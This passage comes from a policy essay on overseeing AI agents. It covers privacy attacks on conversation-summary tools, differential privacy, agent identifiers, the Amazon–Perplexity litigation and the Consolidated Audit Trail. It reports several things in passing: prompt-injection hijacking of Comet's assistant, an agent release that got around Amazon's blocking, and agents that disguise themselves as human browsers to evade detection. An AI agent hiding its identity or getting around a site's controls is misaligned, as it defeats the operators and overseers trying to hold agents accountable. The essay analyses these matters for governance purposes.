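An analyst might learn what share of conversations concerned job applications, but not who was applying. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final output, but they could not offer a mathematical guarantee because the output is free text and the protection depends on models following instructions. They also left out business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through the API, which excludes many of the companies whose agents make decisions about other people.

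Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that the four steps can fail together. They ran a local copy of Clio on a mixture of real chats and invented medical ones. An attacker who knew a few facts about a target and could add conversations to the data recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and used it for the pilot with outside researchers described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). In an appendix to that post, Anthropic argues that this kind of attack is impractical because attackers would not know in advance which question a study was asking or which dates it covered, and their conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues object that the system's privacy then depends on how hard it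 is to insert enough conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results, without success. But they worked from the finished results, so their failure is little evidence that an attack using planted conversations would fail.

Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, which makes it harder to identify people by combining studies. It says it would have to reconsider the risks if researchers followed the same users over time. But researchers would need to do something similar to detect agents' delayed effects.

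### Adding noise to a total

Even simple totals can expose someone. The appendix gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium frustration. If the only other category is high frustration, the remaining conversation must be in it, even if the publisher left that figure out.

Differential privacy is a way to prevent this by adding random noise to results before publishing them. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon (ε). For any result that might come out, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of that result by a factor of at most e^ε:

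P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

Suppose a statistics office wants to publish how many people in a city used an agent to apply for jobs last month. Each person adds at most 1 to this count. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors rare. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is:

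√2 × (the most one person can add) ÷ ε

With ε at 0.5, this is √2 × 1 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.8. If the true count is 12,000, the office might publish 11,998 or 12,003. The figure is as useful as before, and an employer who knew about everyone else in the city still couldn't be confident whether a particular employee was counted.

Counting applications instead of people is harder. If one person's agents may add 10,000 applications, the standard deviation rises to about 28,000, which is negligible in a total of 50 million but makes a total of 50,000 almost meaningless. The office could cap the count at 100 applications per person, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 280. But someone whose agents sent 10,000 would be counted as sending 100, so the total would miss much of the heaviest delegation.

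Publishing repeatedly also weakens privacy, because the epsilons add up. Twelve monthly counts at 0.5 each give a total of 6, and e⁶ is about 400. To keep the whole year at 0.5, the office would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 34 to each monthly count. That much noise hardly affects a count of 12,000 people in a city, but it is nearly as large as a count of 40 in a small town.

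*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. A model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Software adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model then describes each group using its most common keywords, without seeing the conversations. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if a model doesn't follow its instructions about private details.

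Google researchers have since used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, report a total ε of at most 0.04, which is very strict. But that guarantee applies to a single conversation, not to a person. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, it weakens to an ε of 4, and the factor rises from 1.04 to about 55. If an agent opened thousands of sessions for one person, that person would have practically no guarantee.

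Differential privacy also protects only what the office or company publishes. The original records still exist, so it would not protect the recruiter whose employer can read the log.

### One person with many agents

Calculating totals usually requires much less identifying information than tracing does, except when the total is how much one principal controls. Suppose a property company runs 500 agents that bid for flats on ten websites, and each agent has its own pairwise identifiers, a different one for each website. The agents would look like separate bidders to each website, and even if the ten websites pooled their lists, they wouldn't discover that one company was behind them all. Enforcement is also harder. He et al. admit that under their system a website can't ban a principal, who can link new agents, and that a bad reputation doesn't carry over from one agent to the next.

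Identifiers that nobody can link also weaken differential privacy. If the statistics office counts each identifier once, a person with 50 identifiers adds 50 to the count instead of 1. The office would think it was offering an ε of 0.5, but that person's ε would be 25, which guarantees almost no protection. To prevent this, somebody has to know which agents belong to the same person.

The registry records how many agents each principal has. It could publish the number of principals with more than 100 agents, with a little noise added, and nobody else would need to see a name. But it has no record of what the agents did. If the websites sent it every bid, it would have a complete profile of each principal's bidding.

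A split like China's could help. The registry could give the statistics office a temporary code for each principal, and the websites could send the office their bids. The office would know how much each code had bid but not whose it was, while the registry would know the names but not the bids. Changing the codes every three months would prevent the office from building long histories, but it would also hide slow changes in what one principal controls.

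Even this is a lot of information to collect about people who have done nothing wrong, and it would be hard to justify for calendar entries or restaurant bookings. Collecting it makes more sense in markets where concentration can do damage. American futures regulators, for example, identify only traders above a certain size. But a buyer who splits its bids among 500 agents could stay below any threshold that websites applied separately, so the office would have to add up everyone's bids before it knew whom to identify.

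## Who would adopt identifiers, and who would not

A property company that splits its bids among 500 agents has an obvious reason not to identify them. Most other people and companies that use agents have mixed motives. Chan, Kolt and colleagues expect most of the demand for IDs to come from governments, service providers and others who deal with agents, who would then have to persuade deployers and users to supply them.

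### What each party gains and risks

Identifiers would help deployers find out sooner when something goes wrong. Suppose a shopping agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with posts. Each forum can block it, but may not know whom to tell. If the agent shows an ID, its deployer gets complaints from several forums about the same instance and can shut it down. But the deployer also has to pay for the engineering, and becomes easier to sue.

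Others might be more willing to deal with a user's agent if it has an ID. Chan, Wei and colleagues compare this to ride-hailing, where passengers accept lifts from strangers partly because the company has verified the drivers. But sites could also use the information attached to IDs to rank people. If a certain pattern of activity often accompanies fraud, a site might refuse everyone who shows it, including people who have done nothing wrong.

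Service providers want to keep out agents that cause trouble and find out who is responsible for them. Sites that sell advertising also have a financial reason to identify agents, because advertisers pay for views by people and the site has to subtract views by software. But some of these sites would prefer no outside agents at all.

Governments want to investigate fraud and other harm. They could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment, much as banks already check people's identities.

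### Waiting for others to start

An identifier is worth little until others recognise it. Suppose a deployer spends £30,000 a year to give its agents identifiers, and gains £500 a year from each site that treats identified agents better. The deployer needs 60 such sites to break even. Each site has to pay for software that checks identifiers, which is a waste of money if no agents carry them. Neither deployers nor sites therefore gain by starting alone, though all of them might gain by starting together.

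Service providers are in the best position to break this deadlock, because they control something agents need. The job board, for example, offers a higher download limit to agents that use a separate channel. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that providers could build plugins, which connect an AI system to a service, that require IDs. Since anyone could write another plugin that doesn't require one, they suggest that the service itself could slow down visitors without an ID. A site could also let an agent skip a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, if it shows an ID, though this offer becomes less attractive as agents get better at passing the tests.

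*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents declare their identity, their user and their purpose in the headers of ordinary web requests. Sites that don't read these headers would work as before, so each site could start reading them at any time. An agent could also use its user's existing subscriptions without revealing who the user is. If a newspaper offered this, its subscribers would have a reason to want identified agents even if no other site recognised them.

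Better access for identified agents would also give people who run ordinary scripts a reason to adopt identifiers. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a script can use an authenticated agent identity. Sites that reward agents may therefore need to check that an AI model is taking part.

### How HTTPS spread

HTTPS, the encrypted protocol browsers use to fetch pages, is the most encouraging precedent. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a signed file confirming that an encryption key belongs to the site's domain. Many sites went without certificates for years because they usually cost money and were a nuisance to install.

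Google began ranking sites that used HTTPS slightly higher in its search results in 2014. In late 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, started offering the public free HTTPS certificates that software could request and install automatically. Browsers made their warnings about unencrypted pages more prominent, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled all such pages "Not secure". No central authority forced sites to switch to HTTPS. Chan, Kolt and colleagues attribute the switch to awareness of the security benefits and to joint pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations.

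Without IDs, people who run their own agents might be locked out of sites or have to use a deployer, so one proposal is for a service like Let's Encrypt to issue IDs to them. Software could also warn people about agents without IDs, as browsers do about insecure sites.

The comparison with HTTPS has weaknesses. A site that installed a certificate could protect its visitors immediately because their browsers already supported HTTPS, but an agent's identifier does nothing until sites start checking it. A few browser makers could also warn nearly everyone on the web about sites without HTTPS, whereas agents deal with millions of sites whose owners want different things.

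Let's Encrypt could automate its work because it checks only that an applicant controls a domain. Scam sites can therefore get certificates too. An equally cheap service for agents could confirm that an agent holds a certain key, but not that any real person will answer for what it does.

Site operators also had little reason to worry that a certificate would drive visitors away, but an agent that identifies itself gives sites a way to block it.

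### Recognised and then blocked

According to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), Amazon added a rule in November 2025 against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information from websites. A rule like this works only on software that uses its real name, so it would not have stopped an agent that used the name Chrome.

One large site can outweigh many small ones in a deployer's decision about whether to identify its agents. Suppose 50 shops each give identified agents better access, worth £1,000 a year per shop to the deployer, but one very large shop blocks them, which costs the deployer £80,000 a year. Identifying its agents would then leave the deployer £30,000 a year worse off.

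Something similar happened to the User-Agent header, which browsers use to identify themselves. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that sites used the header to disable features in certain browsers, so browser makers added their rivals' names to it. Chrome's header now includes "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi, a smaller browser, mostly sends Chrome's header unchanged. Cryptographic signatures would stop an agent from using another agent's name, but wouldn't force it to identify itself.

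### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of the dispute, taken from its complaint. In November 2024, Amazon objected to an earlier Perplexity feature that bought goods through Prime accounts managed by Perplexity. Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. Comet came out in July 2025, and Amazon soon detected its assistant in customers' accounts. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon sued on 4 November.

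Comet sent the same User-Agent header as Chrome, so Amazon's engineers had to analyse network traffic and browser data to tell the two apart. Amazon said that its conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and that Comet put customers at risk because attackers could hijack its assistant with hidden instructions. Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying a competitor to protect its advertising.

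Both complaints have some basis. Security researchers had found serious flaws in Comet. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and Comet's assistant doesn't show users the sponsored products. Amazon has since put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in its search bar, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports.

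On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon paused the order and threw it out on 4 August.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the judges' reasoning. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which required it to show that Perplexity "accessed" its computers without permission. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They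 also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

But the ruling covers only access under the federal law and a similar Californian one. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as breach of contract. Amazon soon turned to contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to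 store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. When these reports were published, the case against Perplexity was back in the district court.

Amazon argues that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and accept a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Educated Guesswork objects that a site that can choose which software its visitors use could also ban browsers that block ads. Whether an agent must identify itself is a separate question from whether a site may then refuse it. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which large sites may turn them away. Senator Warner's draft bill would do both for some consumer agents.

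The ruling may also make agents harder to recognise. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies that offer agents not to connect their own computers directly to the sites their agents visit. Companies that follow this advice will run more agents through users' own browsers, where the agents' traffic looks much like the user's.

### How many agents identify themselves

The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer and colleagues) found that 21 of its thirty agents have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six explicitly use headers like Chrome's and home or local IP addresses. The company BrowserUse advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

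If ChatGPT Agent were much more popular than the other 29 agents, the signed share of agent traffic could be far higher than one in thirty. Some companies may also disclose more than they document.

Websites are getting better at checking signatures. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category for "signed agents", which act mainly for individual users and whose platforms sign their requests with Web Bot Auth. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that bot-detection companies have started to support the same method. But nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much agent traffic is signed, which would also require an estimate of the traffic from agents that pass as people.

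Deployers also have many schemes to choose from, including Web Bot Auth, Agent Name Service, Drake's registry, McGuinness's instance identifiers, South and colleagues' delegation tokens and China's three systems. Otsuka and colleagues add an IETF draft called AIMS and the signed "cards" that agents can exchange under Google's A2A protocol. *Proof-of-Agentness* mentions two more from academic research, and the headers in *Towards an Agent-First Web* bring the total to thirteen.

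Some of these schemes can be used together. An agent could, for example, sign its requests with Web Bot Auth and also carry a delegation token. But having several schemes that do the same job makes the deadlock worse. If sites were split evenly among four incompatible schemes, the deployer that needed 60 sites to break even would have to wait until 240 sites had adopted one of them.

### Agents without a cooperative deployer

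Some agents will stay outside any scheme that relies on deployers. People can download models with published weights and run agents on their own computers. Agents that use ordinary web pages may be hard to tell from people. Deployers may also ignore the rules of other countries.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues consider whether compute providers, which rent out the computers that AI runs on, could help fill this gap. One agent might run on a laptop, but somebody who wants to run 100,000 capable agents will probably have to rent hardware. The provider could require its largest customers to use identifiers and activity logs. This would cover open-weight models and foreign deployers that rent from the same company, but not small operators or organisations with their own data centres.

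The provider would also need to know what its customers are doing. It can see how many chips a customer rents, but not whether the chips are running agents or weather forecasts. To find out, the provider would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect the work, which could expose confidential data.

A few large companies dominate cloud computing, so this arrangement would let them decide who may run agents on a large scale. Some of them also sell agents. Amazon, for example, has a cloud business, a shop and a shopping assistant. If it could decide whether a competitor's shopping agents met the conditions for renting computers, it could shut them out of both the shop and the cloud. A government could also press these companies to cut off a political opponent's agents. A high size threshold and a right of appeal to someone other than the provider would reduce these dangers, but the providers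 would still have considerable power.

### Certified and less trustworthy

Deployers could also volunteer for certification, in which someone vouches for an agent's behaviour or safeguards. Websites have tried this with privacy seals. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used independent data on website safety to compare sites that had a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with sites that had none. The sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

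Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the sites most eager for a seal were worse than average. A seal helps a dubious site much more than a famous shop that customers already trust, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep dubious sites out. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but visitors were wrong to take it as a good sign.

A voluntary certificate for agents could attract the wrong applicants in the same way. The maker of a well-known assistant might not bother to apply, while the operator of a bot that many sites had blocked would apply at once. To avoid this, a certifier has to make the certificate harder for bad operators to get than for good ones, for example by testing agents itself and withdrawing certificates after complaints. It also needs an income that doesn't depend on how many applicants it approves.

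A plain identifier is less exposed to this problem because it carries no assurance about behaviour. But it could cause the same problem if sites or users started to treat "identified" as meaning "safe".

### Standards, legal protection and mandates

Voluntary standards are the easiest way to begin, and they work best where identified agents get something in return. They let a job board set reasonable limits for agents that identify themselves and check the rest more closely. They do little about operators who expect to be blocked or sued if they identify their agents.

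Governments could instead offer legal protection to deployers that identify their agents, as Werbach proposes for registered agents. But a deployer can save money by leaving its agents unidentified. If its agents cause £1 million of harm a year, and victims can trace a fifth of that harm and recover their losses, the deployer pays £200,000. If identifiers made all of the harm traceable, it would pay £1 million. To leave the deployer no worse off, the law would have to excuse it from £800,000, and victims would receive no more in total than before. Protection from extra penalties, such as punitive damages, would cost victims less but might not be enough to attract the deployers that cause the most harm. A court could also presume that a deployer was at fault if its agent had no identifier, though victims would still have to find the deployer.

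Governments could also require identifiers only for high-stakes services, an approach Chan, Kolt and colleagues favour. Their examples are large financial transactions and contact with people, such as phone calls. They would still let agents without IDs use services in general, because IDs have drawbacks and nobody yet knows all their effects.

A mandate like this is easier to enforce because it applies to the service, and a bank is easy to find and already has a regulator. An agent that runs on a home computer or belongs to a foreign deployer still needs the bank to move money, so the bank can refuse it. The mandate is less effective against an agent that uses the bank's ordinary website and looks like the customer. The bank still knows whose account is being used, and could require customers to declare which agents may use their accounts, with some liability for those who don't.

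Limited mandates, with voluntary standards for everything else, therefore look like the best of these options for tracing serious harm. The mandates would leave out most everyday delegation, including the hiring agent's rejections. But low coverage makes totals so unreliable that a nearly complete count of large payments by agents would be more useful than a count of all delegation that missed an unknown share of it.

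## From seeing delegation to governing it

The American stock and options markets already have a nearly complete record of orders across competing companies. Exchanges and brokers must report every order, filled or not, to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Regulators needed more than a decade to get it, and people are still arguing about who should run it and pay for it.

### The flash crash of 2010

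On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. According to WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate*, authorities struggled to explain why, and one of many theories blamed trading in futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now).

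The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the agency that oversees futures published their joint findings almost five months later. They gave a central role to a program that one large trader had set to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, for example, the program's target rose from 900 to 2,700, even if nobody new wanted to buy.

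Chan, Ezell and colleagues cite the crash as an example of automated systems entering a destabilising feedback loop. Anyone who checked a single trader's records might have found only software doing what its owner had asked.

To see the whole loop, investigators had to combine records that nobody had designed to fit together. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a consultation document, describes the old arrangements. The industry had one audit trail for Nasdaq-listed shares and another for options, and some exchanges kept their own. Regulators could also send brokers electronic requests known as "blue sheets", but the replies covered only completed trades. The records came in different formats and sometimes had no field in common, so investigators couldn't always tell which entries belonged to the same order.

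Records of completed trades also miss spoofing, in which a trader places orders to give a false impression of supply or demand, then cancels them before anyone can fill them. In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash in this way. WatersTechnology's opinion piece *CAT Needed Now More Than Ever* accepts that Sarao broke the law but calls it far-fetched that one person caused the whole crash.

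### Following an order from firm to firm

The SEC proposed a single audit trail twenty days after the crash. Exchanges and brokers now report when a customer places an order, when one firm sends it to another, and when someone changes, cancels or fills it. FINRA CAT, a subsidiary of the industry body that oversees American brokers, runs the database and links these events into what the SEC calls a "daisy chain".

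Suppose a customer asks a small broker to buy 1,000 shares (the order numbers are invented). The broker records the order as A17 and sends it to a larger broker under the number R5, which both firms report. The larger broker records it as B52 and sends it to an exchange under the number R9, which the larger broker and the exchange both report. FINRA CAT can then match A17 to B52 through R5, and B52 to the exchange's entry through R9. It gives the whole chain one identifier.

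In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design for agents, by contrast, every company copies a trace identifier that travels with the task. In the daisy chain, neighbouring firms need to agree only on a number for their own handover, and the exchange doesn't need to know that the small broker exists. Because both sides report each handover, a missing report leaves an unmatched number that somebody can investigate.

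A second code connects orders that the same customer places through different brokers. Each broker converts the customer's tax number into a code by the same method, and a separate part of the system converts that code again. This gives the customer the same ID at every broker without the database needing the tax number. No similar system connects the decisions when agents at ten companies reject the same job applicant.

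The SEC has gradually taken personal information out of the system. In 2020, it excused firms from supplying individuals' tax numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the United States. In January 2026, it made these changes permanent, extended them to companies and foreigners, and allowed the deletion of details already collected. Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

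The 2016 plan for the system projected 58 billion records a day. By 2024, the system was taking in 154 trillion a year, or about 610 billion per trading day.

### Fourteen years and a dispute over the bill

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the rule |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts it |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the exchanges' plan for the system |
| April 2020 | The SEC lets brokers start reporting in five phases |
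| September 2023 | The SEC approves a way to charge exchanges and brokers |
| July 2024 | The exchanges tell the SEC that the system is complete |
| July 2025 | An appeals court throws out the charging arrangement |
| March 2026 | The SEC approves a similar one for two years |
| November 2026 | The SEC proposes to take over the system |

In 2016, the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, partly because trading had grown so much. After several rounds of cuts, the budget for 2026 was about $156 million. These figures leave out what brokers spend preparing their own reports.

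The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) explains the 2025 ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court objected that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the fees on to brokers, and had left the system's actual costs out of its economic analysis. It did not object to how the SEC had divided the fees between exchanges and brokers.

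After the ruling, the system had to run on its reserves. CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges own the system, assumed no fee income in its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025). It started the year with $119 million in reserve, which would have run out by the end of September, and warned the SEC that it might not be able to continue. The SEC then allowed fees until the end of March 2028, and opponents challenged the funding in court again within days.

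The exchanges' control of the system has also caused friction. Each exchange has one vote, but four companies own several exchanges apiece and together hold 21 of the 27 votes. The brokers' regulator, which has a single vote, complains that these companies can impose costs on everyone else.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to scrap the 2012 rule, run the system itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would still report substantially the same information, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) notes that several large exchanges and trading firms had already supported public funding. The system would no longer need the industry's fees, but Congress could cut its budget in any year.

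### What regulators do with the records

The clearest known successes involve tracing. The *CAT Fact Sheet* (2025) from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, cites charges the SEC brought in December 2022 over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. Front-running means trading ahead of a large order one knows is coming. SEC staff used the database to find the suspicious trades and work out how one of the two accused had repeatedly profited from large trades by the other's employer. A single well-timed trade could be luck, so this kind of case depends on seeing many such trades together.

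The SEC also uses the records to study whole markets when it writes rules, which is closer to how an official would use a figure for total delegation. *Government in the Dark*, by the financial industry trade association SIFMA, objects that outsiders can't check these studies because the SEC doesn't release even anonymised data. The complaint is reasonable, and governments would face it again if they based rules on confidential records of agents' activity. They could partly address it by publishing totals with added noise and letting independent researchers repeat the calculations under supervision.

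The system has gaps even in finance. It covers shares and options but not futures, which another agency regulates, so it still wouldn't contain the orders from the selling program in the flash crash. The SEC has also started to delete records older than three years to save money (Markets Media, *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years*, 2026). Three years is long enough for most fraud investigations but could be too short to study slow changes in who or what makes decisions.

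### Recording which algorithm decided

European Union rules deal more directly with delegation. Since January 2018, the market rules known as MiFID II have required investment firms that report a trade to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. The code identifying each algorithm must be unique to a particular set of software or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it. Trading venues must also be able to tell which orders came from algorithms.

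Before these rules, regulators had to infer how much trading was automated. In 2014, the EU's markets authority estimated that high-frequency trading, a very fast form of algorithmic trading, made up 24% of the value of share trading when it counted firms that specialised in it, and 43% when it went by how quickly firms changed or cancelled their orders. Requiring firms to supply a label removes much of this guesswork.

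If a person and an algorithm both help to carry out a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. Two firms with different criteria could label the same arrangement differently, as social media platforms do when they report automated moderation. The algorithm label also covers everything from a simple price rule to an advanced AI system, so a rise in algorithmic trades doesn't necessarily mean that people have handed over more difficult judgements.

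### What would work for agents

Governments could borrow several of these features. If the job board and the recruitment-software company both had to report their dealings to one body, an agent that only one of them reported would appear as an unmatched entry. A version of the European label could record whether a person or an agent rejected each applicant. A code for each applicant, made the same way as the customer ID, would let researchers find repeated rejections without learning anyone's name.

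The amount of data is probably not the main obstacle. Dividing the system's first 2025 budget by the previous year's 154 trillion records gives about $1.60 per million records. At that price, processing a billion agent decisions, about as many as Anthropic screened internally in August 2026, would cost roughly $1,600. An agent's record can contain pages of text, so the real cost would be higher, but a short entry giving only the type of decision, the time and the identifiers might not be much larger than the record of a stock order.

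Agreeing on what to record would be much harder. Firms can do only a few things with an order, and everyone in the market already knows what "cancelled" means. An agent can reject an applicant, rewrite a contract or advise someone to leave a job, and officials would need a separate definition for each kind of decision they wanted to count. Twenty-nine exchanges and associations share responsibility for the CAT, while agents work on millions of websites, many run by people who have never dealt with a regulator.

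Brokers also have a strong reason to report because they need permission to trade, whereas nobody needs a licence to run a hiring agent. The SEC clearly has a mandate to oversee securities markets, but opponents dispute that it covers a database like this. Citadel Securities' *Response to the 2025 CAT Funding Proposal* (2025), from a large trading firm, argues that the SEC can't use its power over exchanges to do indirectly what Congress never let it do directly. A lawsuit in Texas also challenges the SEC's authority. A government that wanted records from every company using agents would have a weaker legal basis than the SEC has, unless it passed a new law.

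Payments are the closest match, because licensed banks on both sides already record each one. Adding one label for payments that an agent started and another for those that a person approved would be a modest change to existing systems. Hiring would need more new law.

A full record system could also take too long to build. Exchanges completed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) twelve years after the SEC adopted the rule requiring it, whereas Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% to 26% in five months. To learn about delegation soon, governments will have to start with samples and surveys.

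### Who would act on a total

Suppose officials learn that agents make 60% of the rejections in a city, most of them without anyone's approval. No single authority is responsible for deciding whether this is too much delegation. A labour regulator might look at hiring, a financial regulator at loans and a court at legal filings. As Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out, one agent could provide services that different bodies regulate, such as financial and legal advice, so its developer could gain influence across several fields without any one regulator overseeing them all.

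Stein and colleagues think governments should take the lead and connect usage figures with reports of harm. If a regulator receives 30 complaints that a hiring agent rejected people because of their age, it needs to know how many people the agent rejected in total. Thirty complaints among 3,000 rejections would be 1%, while 30 among 3 million would be 0.001%. Even the higher rate wouldn't prove discrimination, but it would help the regulator decide where to look first.

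Some of the necessary powers already exist. Stein and colleagues note that Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. The office could therefore ask employers how many applicants their agents reject, although it couldn't order them to change anything. The American drug regulator, by contrast, monitors what happens to people who take a medicine and can then add a warning or take the medicine off the market. Stein and colleagues also report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective steps.

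Since 2024, Anthropic has begun publishing figures on its agents, and the Bank of England has asked financial firms about theirs. These efforts supply some of the information needed to oversee delegation, but publishing a figure doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

**Approval thresholds.** Banks could require a person to approve large payments by agents, and financial regulators could make this compulsory. Good data would help them set the threshold. Suppose agents make a million payments a month, of which 20,000 exceed £5,000 and 200,000 exceed £500. At five minutes per approval, the higher threshold would take about 1,700 hours a month and the lower one about 17,000. Without extra staff, most approvers under the lower threshold would be responsible in name only.

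**Pauses.** For most of the trading day, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if a broad share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. In the flash crash, prices in one futures market recovered after a five-second pause. Websites with separate channels for agents could pause those channels, and deployers could stop their own agents. But Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that stopping an agent may be hard if other systems depend on it or if its user would fall behind competitors.

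Pauses are suited to sudden problems, such as shopping agents that keep outbidding one another, but do little about a gradual build-up of reliance on agents. A planned pause could still help show whether that reliance is reversible. If employers had to hire without agents for one week a year, officials would learn how many employers were still able to do it.

**Limits on concentration.** In the earlier example, one model accounted for 45,000 of the 60,000 rejections by agents. Employers responsible for 15,000 of those rejections would have to switch models to bring its share down to half. Competition authorities can block mergers and punish abuses, but they usually can't cap the share of a company that grew because customers preferred its product. Financial regulators have somewhat more power. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which lets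 regulators set standards for its resilience. A cap might also achieve less than expected, because different models can share faults if they were trained on similar data.

**Decisions reserved for people.** In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that some important government decisions should require human deliberation, even when an AI system would be faster or better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop practising. Legislatures could reserve decisions in this way, and courts and public bodies could do the same for their own work.

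The EU already has a partial version. Its General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The restriction has exceptions, including explicit consent, and it does little about recruiters who approve whatever an agent recommends.

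### When everyone can see it and nobody stops

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford distinguished seeing a system from understanding it, and argued that making a system transparent can achieve little if the people who see its faults have no power to change it. Someone could publish a perfect count of rejections by agents every month without affecting any employer.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues present visibility as a foundation for governing agents, not a substitute for it. Their comparisons with human institutions support this. Shareholders read a company's accounts and can in some cases dismiss its managers, and citizens can request government records and then vote. The job applicants and the official with the monthly count have no comparable power over the employers.

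Companies can also use their influence against the measurement itself. The American Securities Association, which sued over the CAT's funding, reported lobbying expenses of $90,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and $70,000 in the third, in filings that mentioned the system. Its chief executive called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The privacy concern is serious, and the SEC has removed the most sensitive details. But the association also represents firms that pay for the system, and a register of agents would probably attract opponents with similarly mixed motives.

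Competition makes the objection stronger. Suppose 200 employers in a city could each save £50,000 a year by letting agents reject applicants without review. Each employer that does so also makes experienced recruiters harder to find, which costs every employer in the city, itself included, £400 a year. An employer that switches therefore gains £49,600 a year, whatever the others do. But if all 200 switch, each saves £50,000 and loses £80,000, leaving it £30,000 a year worse off. They could all know these figures and still switch, because any employer that went back to human review on its own would be £49,600 a year worse off.

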